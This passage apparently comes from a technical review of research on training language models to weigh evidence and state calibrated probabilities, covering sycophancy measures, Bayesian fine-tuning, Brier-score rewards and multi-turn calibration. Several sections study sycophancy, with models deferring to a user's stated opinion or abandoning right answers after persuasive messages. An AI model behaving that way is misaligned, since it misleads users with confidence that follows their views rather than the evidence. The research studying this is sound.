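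The model states its posterior under three conditions. The neutral prompt tells it to suppose that E happens. The third-party prompt says that a named stranger believes X because of E, and the user prompt says "I believe" instead. The difference between the user and third-party conditions measures the extra weight that an opinion gets because the user holds it. Most sycophancy tests lack this control. For GPT-4o mini, a stranger's opinion raised the log-odds of X by 0.323, and the user's opinion added only another 0.075. Without the control, the whole 0.398 would have looked like deference to the user.

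This shift in log-odds is one of their two measures of sycophancy. The other is the change in Bayesian error when an opinion enters the prompt. The wording of the prompts weakens both measures. The neutral condition presents E as a fact, but the others present it only as a speaker's reason, which could be wrong. The researchers compare all three answers with the same P*, which is computed as if the speaker's report were certainly true and the speaker's opinion had no weight.

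Opinions account for little of the total error. Across the six untrained models in the main comparison, the average error was about 0.30 with no opinion in the prompt and 0.31 with the user's opinion, so even without an opinion, the models were far from their own computed posteriors.

### When sycophancy improves the answer

Atwell and colleagues use the term "compensatory distortion" for cases in which a user's opinion happens to push a model toward the right posterior. Suppose a user says, "I believe it was a rook because it was in a flock." If the prior for "rook" is 0.20, the flock justifies a posterior of 0.43. The average effect of a user's opinion on Llama 3.2 3B was 0.551 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7 (assuming natural logarithms). A model that underreacts to the flock and says 0.30 would move to the correct 0.43 on hearing the user's opinion, although the opinion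 is not evidence for the rook. A model that overreacts and says 0.50 would move to 0.63, and its error would about triple.

The researchers split their data by whether a model's neutral posterior was too high or too low before the user's opinion raised it. Where it was too high, the error grew by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. Where it was too low, the error shrank by 0.09 to 0.36. The growth was inevitable, because raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from the target. The shrinkage is informative, because a large enough rise could have overshot the target and increased the error. Averaged over all items, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the change in error for the six models lay between −0.03 and +0.06.

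If a model underreacts to evidence, removing the influence of the user's opinion and changing nothing else would make its posteriors less accurate by this standard.

### Recalibrating with odds ratios

Atwell and colleagues also tried to reduce the error without training. When they asked the models for a prior as a percentage, the average Brier score was 0.296, worse than the 0.25 that a model gets by always answering 0.50. They corrected the priors with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and this improved the score to 0.158. Correcting the prior alone increased the Bayesian error, because the stated posterior was still based on the old prior. They therefore multiplied the odds of the stated posterior by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones and recomputed P* from the new prior, which reduced the error.

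Calibration doesn't improve the size of the update, though. The correction multiplies the odds of the stated posterior by some factor, and recomputing P* from the new prior multiplies its odds by the same factor, so the distance between them in log-odds stays the same. If a model says 0.70 after hearing about the flock, but its own numbers imply 0.57, the gap is 2.4 decibans. If calibration lowers the prior from 0.80 to 0.50, the two posteriors become 0.37 and 0.25, which are still 2.4 decibans apart. Except on items where a probability is exactly 0 or 1, the drop in error must therefore come from the probabilities moving to a different part of the scale. Llama 3.2 3B's total shift on the sycophancy measure also barely changed, from 0.551 before calibration to 0.545 after it.

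### BayesSFT and BayesDPO

To change the updates themselves, Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, in two ways. One, BayesSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each of the three tasks, the researchers picked the 200 items (600 in all) on which the untrained model's neutral posterior was closest to P*. They then trained the model to give that neutral posterior in all three conditions. The examples are therefore the model's own best answers, with no corrections of bad ones.

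BayesDPO adapts direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. People normally choose the preferred answer, but here the researchers took two candidate posteriors and preferred the one closer to the computed target, P*. This method can correct mistakes, but each pair shows only which answer is better, not by how much. If P* is 0.57, for example, 0.60 is preferred over both 0.64 and 0.90, and the label is the same in each case.

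Both methods reduced the Bayesian error in all three conditions. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds toward the opinion in the prompt. The model gave either a single answer to each question or five sampled ones. (The parts don't add up exactly to the totals in the paper.)

| Model | Answers per question | Shift from a stranger's opinion | Extra shift if it is the user's | Total shift |
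|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 1 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Untrained | 5 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 5 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

With single answers, the total shift fell by a third after BayesSFT and by 40% after BayesDPO. The user-specific part fell by 90% after BayesSFT, which is the strongest support for the claim that the training reduces sycophancy. But the shift caused by a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model learned from the examples to treat the user and the stranger alike, mostly by giving the stranger's opinion more weight.

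The r/(1 − r) rule for a source that is right a fraction r of the time converts these shifts into reliabilities. The untrained model treated the user as right 76% of the time and a stranger as right 49% of the time. After BayesSFT, the figures were 68% and 66%. Writing "my neighbour Tom believes it was a rook" would therefore sway the trained model almost as much as writing "I believe it was a rook", whereas the untrained model would have given Tom's belief almost no weight.

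The training target gave opinions no weight, so the model moved away from its target in the third-party condition when it began giving weight to strangers' opinions. Some weight may be right, since people who give a reason for an opinion are often better than chance. Nobody calculated how much weight Tom's opinion should get, so it is unclear whether the change is a fault.

BayesSFT did worse with five answers. The total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77, and although the user-specific part fell, the stranger's part more than tripled. On items where the model's neutral posterior was already too high, the extra error caused by the user's opinion also grew after BayesSFT, from 0.07 to 0.12 with single answers and from 0.14 to 0.22 with five. BayesDPO reduced the total shift and the user-specific part with both single answers and five, and with five it did not change the weight of a stranger's opinion,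 so there is stronger evidence that it reduced sycophancy.

Several things make even that result tentative. The researchers describe no held-out questions, so the model may have seen some test items during training. An appendix gives the total shift after BayesSFT as 0.030, but the main results give 0.776. Selecting the 600 most coherent answers may also have favoured easy items. About 17% of the computed posteriors were exactly 0 or 1, and a model that gives 100% both before and after reading the evidence counts as perfectly coherent even if it ignored the evidence.

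Pal and colleagues found that posteriors computed in this way usually predicted a diagnosis better than the stated ones. Training toward the computed number could therefore make a model more accurate as well as more coherent, as long as a frozen copy of the model supplies the likelihoods. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the target by rating every argument as uninformative.

### Learning from an ideal assistant's guesses

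In an artificial task, the Bayesian target can be computed without relying on the model's own likelihoods. Linlu Qiu and colleagues built one for a method they call Bayesian teaching, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines the internals of the models that Qiu's team trained.

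An assistant recommends flights to a user over five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed but hidden weight for each feature, one of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. After each round the assistant learns which flight the user picked. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every combination of weights, and after each choice it applies

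P(weights | choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | weights) × P(weights | earlier choices),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". It then recommends the flight with the highest expected total under its current beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the flights that users picked. The ideal assistant is often wrong, because a few choices aren't enough to determine four weights. In the first round it has no earlier choices to use, and even in the fifth it matches the user's pick only 81% of the time. Training on its recommendations still worked better than training on the users' picks. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model trained on the recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the model trained on the users' picks did so 69% of the time. Without fine-tuning,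 Gemma was near the chance level of one in three. The model trained on the recommendations was also better at predicting the users' picks.

A likely reason is that the true answers are noisy. Two users with the same history can pick different flights in the next round, because their choices depend partly on preference weights that can't be known from the conversation. For a given history, the ideal assistant always recommends the flight that the evidence supports. With enough data, training on true answers should teach the same pattern, since the noise averages out. The experiments show how much less data is needed when the training targets are already averaged.

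The guess-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true answers. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the ideal assistant's (0.61 compared with 0.30).

Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the model represents anything like the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recover the ideal assistant's beliefs about each weight. From about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers onward, the probes could recover these beliefs from both trained models, and more accurately from the one trained on guesses. They could hardly recover them from the untrained model.

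A probe can detect a belief that doesn't affect the model's answer, so the researchers also tested whether overwriting the belief changed the answer. They averaged the activations from conversations in which the user clearly liked, for example, short flights, and blended this average into the activations of a different conversation. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.50 on this test. Gemma scored 0.77 when trained on guesses and 0.52 when trained on true answers. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and close to chance in Qwen 2.5 7B, so this kind of training doesn't always produce it.

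Finally, they used an ordinary program to choose the best flight based on the beliefs that the probes recovered. For the guess-trained model, the program's choices agreed with the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own choices. For the model trained on true answers, the figures were 78% and 69%. The guess-trained model therefore uses nearly all of what it has worked out about the user, while the other model leaves some of it unused. Any remaining gap to the ideal assistant comes mostly from the beliefs themselves.

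The researchers also report that the trained models are more decisive than their teacher, the ideal assistant. The guess-trained model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, while the ideal assistant's policy gave its own choice 0.46. This gap is hard to interpret as overconfidence because the 0.46 comes from a formula that converts expected totals into choice probabilities, with a setting that determines how sharply it favours the best option. It isn't the assistant's chance of being right, which was 0.81 in the last round. The training examples contained only the assistant's top choice, without probabilities, so the model could learn how sure to be only from how often a given choice recurred.

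### Targets from probabilistic programs

Flight recommendations have one fixed structure, and someone had to write the ideal assistant by hand. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a new ideal reasoner for every situation. The model first invents a short scenario with questions, for example about the strength of an athlete who won most of her matches but lost one. It then writes a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies how likely each hidden fact is and how likely each observation would be given those facts. Running the program yields the posterior for each question. The method produced 14,912 scenarios in sports, healthcare and general settings, with 59,633 questions.

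The training target is the whole posterior. The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and trained the model to assign each whole number its share of the probability, with the loss

−Σ pₖ × ln(p̂ₖ),

where pₖ is the program's probability for the number k and p̂ₖ is the model's. A second version of the training used only the mean of the posterior as a single correct number. The two versions had identical scenarios, so comparing them shows what the shape of the distribution adds.

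Training on full posteriors improved calibration much more than training on means. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.281 for the untrained Llama 3 8B, 0.216 after training on means and 0.112 after training on full posteriors. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 60.0% to 61.2% with the full posteriors. A simpler method, dividing the untrained model's scores by one constant tuned on each dataset, did slightly better, with a gap of 0.100. Applying the same adjustment after training reduced the gap to 0.069, so training improved calibration beyond what rescaling alone could achieve.

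The model also got closer to the programs' answers in scenarios with patterns absent from training. A version trained only on sports scenarios improved on healthcare ones too. After training, its answers in the sports scenarios matched those of human judges about as well as the programs' answers did, with R² (the share of variation explained) rising from 0.509 to 0.775.

The flight task was a harder test of transfer because none of the training scenarios resembled it. Accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, where chance is 33.3%. The average logarithmic penalty fell from 2.91 to 1.25, but this was still slightly worse than giving each flight a probability of one third, which yields ln 3, or about 1.10. The trained model had become much less sure of its guesses but very little better at reading this unfamiliar kind of evidence. A model trained this way might have modest confidence both before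 and after reading a strange counterargument.

### Rewarding a model for the right probability

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead of examples. The model reads the evidence, reports a probability p, and receives a reward of 1 − (p − p*)², where p* is the known posterior. This is a Brier reward with the posterior in place of the outcome.

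Qwen3-8B was trained separately on three kinds of evidence. The first was a table of 300 past cases with five yes-or-no features each. The second was a set of short weather descriptions, with hail probabilities from a network that experts designed for severe-weather forecasting. The third was a set of written clinical notes about simulated patients, where the model estimated the chance of a respiratory infection. On all three, the rewarded model's probabilities moved closer to the correct ones.

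The researchers also gave the model decisions to make, with stated penalties for false alarms and for misses. They separated losses caused by inaccurate beliefs from losses caused by failing to act on accurate ones. Suppose a warning is worth issuing whenever the chance of hail is above 0.30, and the true chance is 0.40. A model that issues no warning has the first kind of loss if it reported 0.20 and the second kind if it reported 0.40. Training on probabilities alone reduced the losses from inaccurate beliefs, but decisions improved much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. More of the gain carried over when its reported probability was still in the context. Training on decisions alone led the model to choose better actions but barely improved its stated probabilities, and the benefit was much smaller when it had to state a probability before choosing.

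Splitting the training examples between the two rewards improved both beliefs and decisions, whether or not the model could see its stated probability. Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their own stated probabilities, and rewarding only the stated probability doesn't seem to fix that. If a user's objection lowers its confidence in "crow" to 0.33, a model trained only that way might report 0.33 and still advise the user to record a crow.

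Their tests of larger models also revealed a problem with the target. The researchers built the tables so that the right probability depended only on how many features were present. When they instead based the right answer on past cases with exactly the same features as the new one, the models' losses fell. Some of what had looked like bad reasoning was a different, reasonable assumption about how the data arose. A posterior is right only relative to such an assumption, and the two sides of an ordinary argument may not share one.

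### What carries over to an ordinary argument

When a user writes that the bird was in a flock, the message doesn't come with a table or program that gives the likelihoods. Of the methods here, only that of Atwell and colleagues applies to such a message as it stands, because it asks the model for the missing likelihoods. A program can also supply them, but someone has to write the numbers into it. If a language model writes that 40% of crows and 60% of rooks are in flocks, when the true shares are 20% and 60%, the target posterior for "crow" becomes 0.73 instead of 0.57. Every example about flocks would then teach the model to underreact in the same way, and precise targets would only make it learn this error faster. However, an ornithologist can read the 40% in the program and correct it, while a judge's score for the strength of an argument contains nothing so definite to check.

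The evidence for transfer weakens as the new task becomes less like the training task. Sun and colleagues found that the gains held for cost settings they had not trained on and for decisions with a third option, but they trained a separate version of the model for each kind of evidence and did not test any version on the other kinds. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bayesian teaching transferred to recommendation tasks with a similar structure. Zhang and colleagues' own models improved across topics, but hardly at all on the flight task. A user's objection differs from the training tasks more than any of these do, since it may rest on a retracted study, a misremembered fact or a personal impression, and each would need its own likelihoods.

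The models in these experiments also had no answer of their own to defend. They read the evidence fresh and gave one number, so nothing in this training would counter the pull that Kumaran and colleagues found toward a model's own visible answer. A result from Tsvilodub and colleagues hints that this may matter. When they blocked parts of the guess-trained model's attention so that it had to carry its beliefs forward from one round to the next, its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead let it gather all the evidence at the end, agreement fell only to 0.68. The model seems to work mostly by rereading the conversation each time, and in a dispute that conversation would include its own first answer.

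A program could in principle cover this case too. It could generate the model's first answer, simulate a user who objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones, with or without giving a reason, and calculate the posterior after each message. The training target would then give a small weight to "Are you sure?" and a large one to the pale skin at the bill. Zhang and colleagues name interactive settings as a next step, but none of these four teams has trained a model on such exchanges.

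## Training experiments scored on outcomes

Outcome scoring needs only questions whose answers the trainer can check, whereas a computed target needs someone to supply likelihoods. Researchers have applied outcome scoring to trivia, mathematics, biology and debates between models. In each experiment, a model or a small classifier attached to it gives a probability, and training favours probabilities that agree with what turned out to be true. Depending on the experiment, the model first reads only a question, a question followed by a series of experimental results, or a conversation in which someone disagrees.

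### A single answer

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR, whose reward is the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer, on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only to predict text. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. Answering each question takes facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of these paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had good reason to be more confident on some questions than others.

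For comparison, the researchers rewarded another copy only for correct answers. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to estimate the chance that each of that copy's answers was right. In the table, the *calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. The last three columns show averages over six datasets of general knowledge, science and mathematics that were not used in training.

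| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

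After training on correctness alone, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a Brier score of 0.37, the score it would get by claiming certainty in every answer. A model that is always certain cannot respond in proportion to a challenge, because under Bayes' rule no evidence changes a prior of 1.

RLCR lost less than one point of accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error. Most of the improvement came from getting the general level of confidence right. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a probability of 0.62 would have a Brier score of 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21. The model also learned, to some extent, to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.69, where 0.50 is guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR halved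 the untrained model's calibration error, but the error was still 21 points.

A second version, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also tried starting the training with 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This produced the best calibration, but accuracy outside mathematics fell sharply.

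In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics training on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and added harder competition problems to the test. RLCR again produced better calibration than training on correctness alone, but its calibration error on mathematics was between 0.16 and 0.29. It also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, 2.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 on a Llama model, compared with 0.9 in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment.

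Their own method has the model state two numbers, its confidence c in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract λ(c − r)² if the answer is right and λr² if it is wrong, with separate weights λ for the two cases. This reduced the calibration error further on all three models, for example from 0.28 to 0.19 on unfamiliar tasks for the Llama model. But the extra terms mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both weights equal λ and the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is highest at

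c = q / (1 + λq(1 − q)),

which is below q. At λ = 1, a model whose evidence supports 0.80 does best by saying 0.69, and one whose evidence supports 0.57 does best by saying 0.46. A smaller λ gives a smaller bias. Overconfident models may come out better calibrated partly because the reward leans the other way. In the crow example, a model that had fully learned this policy would rate its answer below even odds after the remark about the flock, although a crow would still be the likelier bird.

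Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and a checker marks the answer. The loss then looks at the probability P(k) that the model gives to each whole number k from 0 to 100 as its confidence:

Σₖ P(k) × (k/100 − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model samples one number and learns how well that number did. This loss grades all 101 numbers at once. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right.

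### Evidence that arrives one result at a time

Igoe and colleagues, who devised the update slope, used the Brier score to train models to weigh evidence. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training hypotheses about biology. Each is about the withheld result of a real experiment, such as whether the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. In this example, it reads that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raised it by about as much in a skin cell line, along with four results for other drugs.

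The hypotheses concern the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. Experts ranked the kinds of result by relevance, and most lists mix closely related results with irrelevant ones. Half the hypotheses are true, and a model that always outputs a probability of 0.50 has a Brier score of 0.25.

These lists pair a fixed claim with evidence of varying strength, two features of a good test of proportional updating. But they don't show the model a user who disagrees or its own earlier answer.

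Igoe and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and gave it a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the hypothesis proved true and 0 if not. They did not need a separate point for correctness, because the model cannot swap the hypothesis for an easier one. For each prompt, the model that answers without reasoning samples eight probabilities, and training makes those with above-average rewards more common. A single prompt therefore always pushes toward 0 or 1, and over many prompts the pushes balance at the share of true hypotheses among those with similar evidence.

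They call the trained models Ibis0. One states a probability immediately, one reasons first, and one is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text and is trained on the logarithmic score. They compared these with the untrained Qwen3 and two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The figures are averages over the three fields.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
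|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well but still had worse Brier scores than a model that always says 0.50. Most of their probabilities were too low, given that half the hypotheses were true. Much of this gap came from how the probabilities were scaled. Igoe and colleagues fitted two constants, a and b, to known outcomes in each field and replaced every log-odds with a × log-odds + b. This improved the Brier scores of Claude Opus 5 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206, level with the Ibis0 model that reasons first. The other two Ibis0 models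 still scored better, at 0.192 and 0.171.

The same adjustment also changes the size of updates, because a multiplies every shift, while b cancels when one probability is compared with the next. Someone with enough known outcomes could therefore correct a model that overreacts by the same factor everywhere, but no single factor can correct a model that moves too far on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

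### From accurate probabilities to proportional shifts

The reward scored each probability separately, not the change in probability after a new result. In training, each hypothesis appeared with a fixed number of results between 2 and 16, so the model did not see the same hypothesis before and after a new result. In theory, scoring single probabilities is enough to teach the model to update correctly, because the shift between two honest reports is the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

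Small errors in two probabilities can make up a large part of the change between them. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.60 and then, with no new evidence, 0.70, only because its answers vary at random. Both answers can be calibrated, meaning that 60% of the claims it gives 0.60 and 70% of the claims it gives 0.70 are true. But the best estimate from both answers is about 0.65, so the shift was about twice as large as it should have been. A model can therefore pass every calibration check and still have an update slope near 0.5.

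Igoe and colleagues measured the slope on 256 test hypotheses in each field. They gave each model every hypothesis 17 times, first with no results, then adding one at a time up to 16, always in the same order. Each added result produces one update, w, which is the shift in log-odds measured in decibans.

They set aside the updates in which the number did not change and sorted the rest into five groups by w, from strongly downward to strongly upward. They also sorted them into five groups by the probability the model started from, since a hypothesis that starts at 0.90 is likelier to be true whatever the next result is. Within each starting group s, they compared a group of updates with the group whose average was closest to zero, and then combined the starting groups:

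ψ = 10 × log₁₀[Σₛ(aₛdₛ/nₛ) / Σₛ(bₛcₛ/nₛ)]

Here a and b count the true and false hypotheses after the updates in question, c and d count them after the near-zero updates, and n is the total. Suppose there is one starting group, and 60 of 100 hypotheses are true after large upward updates, compared with 50 of 100 after near-zero ones. The ratio is (60 × 50)/(40 × 50) = 1.5, so ψ is 1.8 decibans. If the model moved 6 decibans on average, it moved more than three times as far as it should have.

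The update slope β is the slope of the best line through the origin when ψ is plotted against x, the average update in each group minus the average in the near-zero group:

β = Σ(x × ψ) / Σx²

The next table gives the slopes and two tests of consistency. The results on the following pages depend on these tests as much as on the slopes.

| Model | Update slope | Extra weight for a result in first place (decibans) | Inconsistency on mirrored results (decibans) |
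|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.13 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | between 0.13 and 0.89 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.89 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | between 0.41 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.41 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

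All the models overreacted. When a model moves from 0.50 to 0.80, the justified move is to about 0.54 for the untrained Qwen3, 0.64 for the classifier, and 0.77 for the Ibis0 model that answers at once. Only that Ibis0 model had a margin of error that included a slope of 1. Scoring single probabilities was therefore enough to bring one model's shifts close to proportional, but the classifier still moved more than twice as far as it should have, despite having the best Brier score and AUROC.

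The slope of 0.89 shows very little about how the model handles evidence as weak as "Are you sure?" The calculation excludes the 68% of its updates that were exactly zero. Leaving the number alone was often right, because many of the results were irrelevant by design. But if the model also ignored modest evidence, those updates would be excluded too, and its score would not drop. The formula also weights each group by x², so a group that moved 8 decibans counts 64 times as much as one that moved 1.

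Random variation in a model's answers has the opposite effect, pulling the slope toward zero. Igoe and colleagues drew one answer per prompt, so they caution that this noise makes the models that answer in text appear to overreact more than they do. The classifier always gives the same number for the same prompt, so this noise cannot explain its slope of 0.41.

Some of the classifier's success has little to do with weighing evidence. On genetic variants, it gave the correct verdict an average probability of 0.73 before it read any results, and reading all 16 results raised that by only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to patterns in how variants are inherited together. On the genes that cancer cells need, the classifier started near 0.50 and gained 0.18, which is better evidence that it used the results.

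On average, every model updated in the right direction, raising a hypothesis's probability after results that supported it and lowering it after results that contradicted it. The models were much worse at reserving large updates for the most relevant results. The correlation between the size of an update and the experts' ranking was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the field, for the Ibis0 model that answers at once, and 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier.

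### Order and contradictory results

A model whose probability summarizes the evidence should give the same number whatever order the evidence comes in. Igoe and colleagues tested this by placing one strong, relevant result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with the same neutral results around it. The classifier gave the result about 1 deciban more weight in first place than later, a difference of about six percentage points near a probability of 0.50. Claude Opus 5 and the Ibis0 model that reasons first gave it slightly less. Reasoning reduced the advantage of first place by about half a deciban, both before and after training.

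Their other test used contradictory evidence. They took the clearest supporting result for a hypothesis and made a mirror image of it, for example by turning a rise in gene activity into an equal fall with the same statistical significance. They then measured how far the model moved after the supporting result alone, after the contradicting one alone, and after both together. If the two are independent, their weights should add up. A model that moves +5 decibans for one and −4 for the other should move +1 for the pair, and the inconsistency is the gap between that sum and the move it makes. (This test covered only two of the fields, because the catalogue of genetic variants doesn't record failed associations.)

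Training reduced the inconsistency from 7.54 decibans to under 1 in both models trained with reinforcement learning, and to 4.16 in the classifier. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model without this training, at 0.26, although its probabilities scored worse than always answering 0.50. Adding up evidence consistently and weighting it correctly are separate skills, as tests of coherence in other settings also suggested.

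Adding up the evidence is also only an approximate standard here, because two opposite readings of the same experiment are hardly independent. A careful biologist might conclude that the measurement was unreliable and give less weight to both. The test is still relevant to disputes, where a model often has to combine the reason for its own answer with a user's equally strong reason against it.

### A field missing from the training data

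To test whether the skill transfers to a new field, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. They split the Brier score into calibration and a form of discrimination. Calibration is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were true. The discrimination part measures how widely the share of true hypotheses varies from low stated probabilities to high ones. For each part, they calculated how much of the gain from training on all three fields remained when the tested field was left out of training.

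| Field missing from training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained on the other two | Brier score, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration carried over, but almost none of the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did. In two of the three fields, the model would have done better by always giving a probability of 0.50. Igoe and colleagues note that even the calibration result may be partly due to the design, because half the hypotheses in every field were true. A model that had learned only to keep its probabilities centred on 0.50 would look better calibrated in a new field without understanding that field.

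For counterarguments, this would mean that a model trained on biology might be suitably cautious about a legal objection but unable to tell whether the objection was strong. The transfer test measured the accuracy of the probabilities but not the update slope, so how far confidence shifts in an unfamiliar field remains unknown.

Despite its better probabilities, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models when the researchers asked which experiment to run next. But experiments selected using a separate calculation based on Ibis0's probabilities yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those the best prompted frontier model chose.

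### Calibration at each turn of a conversation

Unlike EDB-Bio, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) includes someone who disagrees with the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure calibration error separately at each turn of a conversation. At turn T, they sort the model's responses into bands of confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of responses in each band.

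In their tests, a model answers a factual question and then receives a message that uses a persuasive strategy chosen at random from a set. For each model, the first two rows of the table show the error in percentage points on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The first row uses confidence read from the probability of the answer's tokens, and the second uses the confidence the model states. The last row is for a method described below.

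| Model | Source of confidence | Error at turn 1 | Error at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token probabilities | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained probe | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Token probabilities | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stated | 43.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained probe | 7.7 | 3.1 |

One persuasive message made both models much more overconfident. Llama changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just abandoned a right answer. Confidence here means confidence in the model's current answer, so a switch from "crow" to "rook" can count as a rise. The errors therefore measure how far a user can trust the model at each turn, not how far the model moved.

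For their remedy, MTCal, Zhang and colleagues train a probe, a small network that reads the language model's hidden activations and outputs a confidence. For each turn, they sort the responses into bands by token probability, calculate the accuracy in each band, and penalize the squared gap between that accuracy and the probe's output. The probe kept the calibration error low at turn 2, and a probe trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other question sets. MTCal doesn't change the language model, so the model's own stated probability stays as badly calibrated as before.

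A probe can also have a low error at every turn without using the content of the user's argument. In the crow example, the right probabilities are 0.78 after "Are you sure?", 0.57 after the flock and 0.33 after the description of the bill. If users send the three messages equally often, a model that gives 0.56 after each of them has a calibration error of zero at turn 2, but its Brier score is 0.034 worse than that of a model that tells the messages apart. MTCal's training target has the same weakness because it averages over all the messages in a band. The target differs between a bare and a supported challenge only if they leave the model with different token probabilities. The persuasive messages were sent at random, regardless of the model's answer, so the probe could not learn from them which kinds of objection tend to be right.

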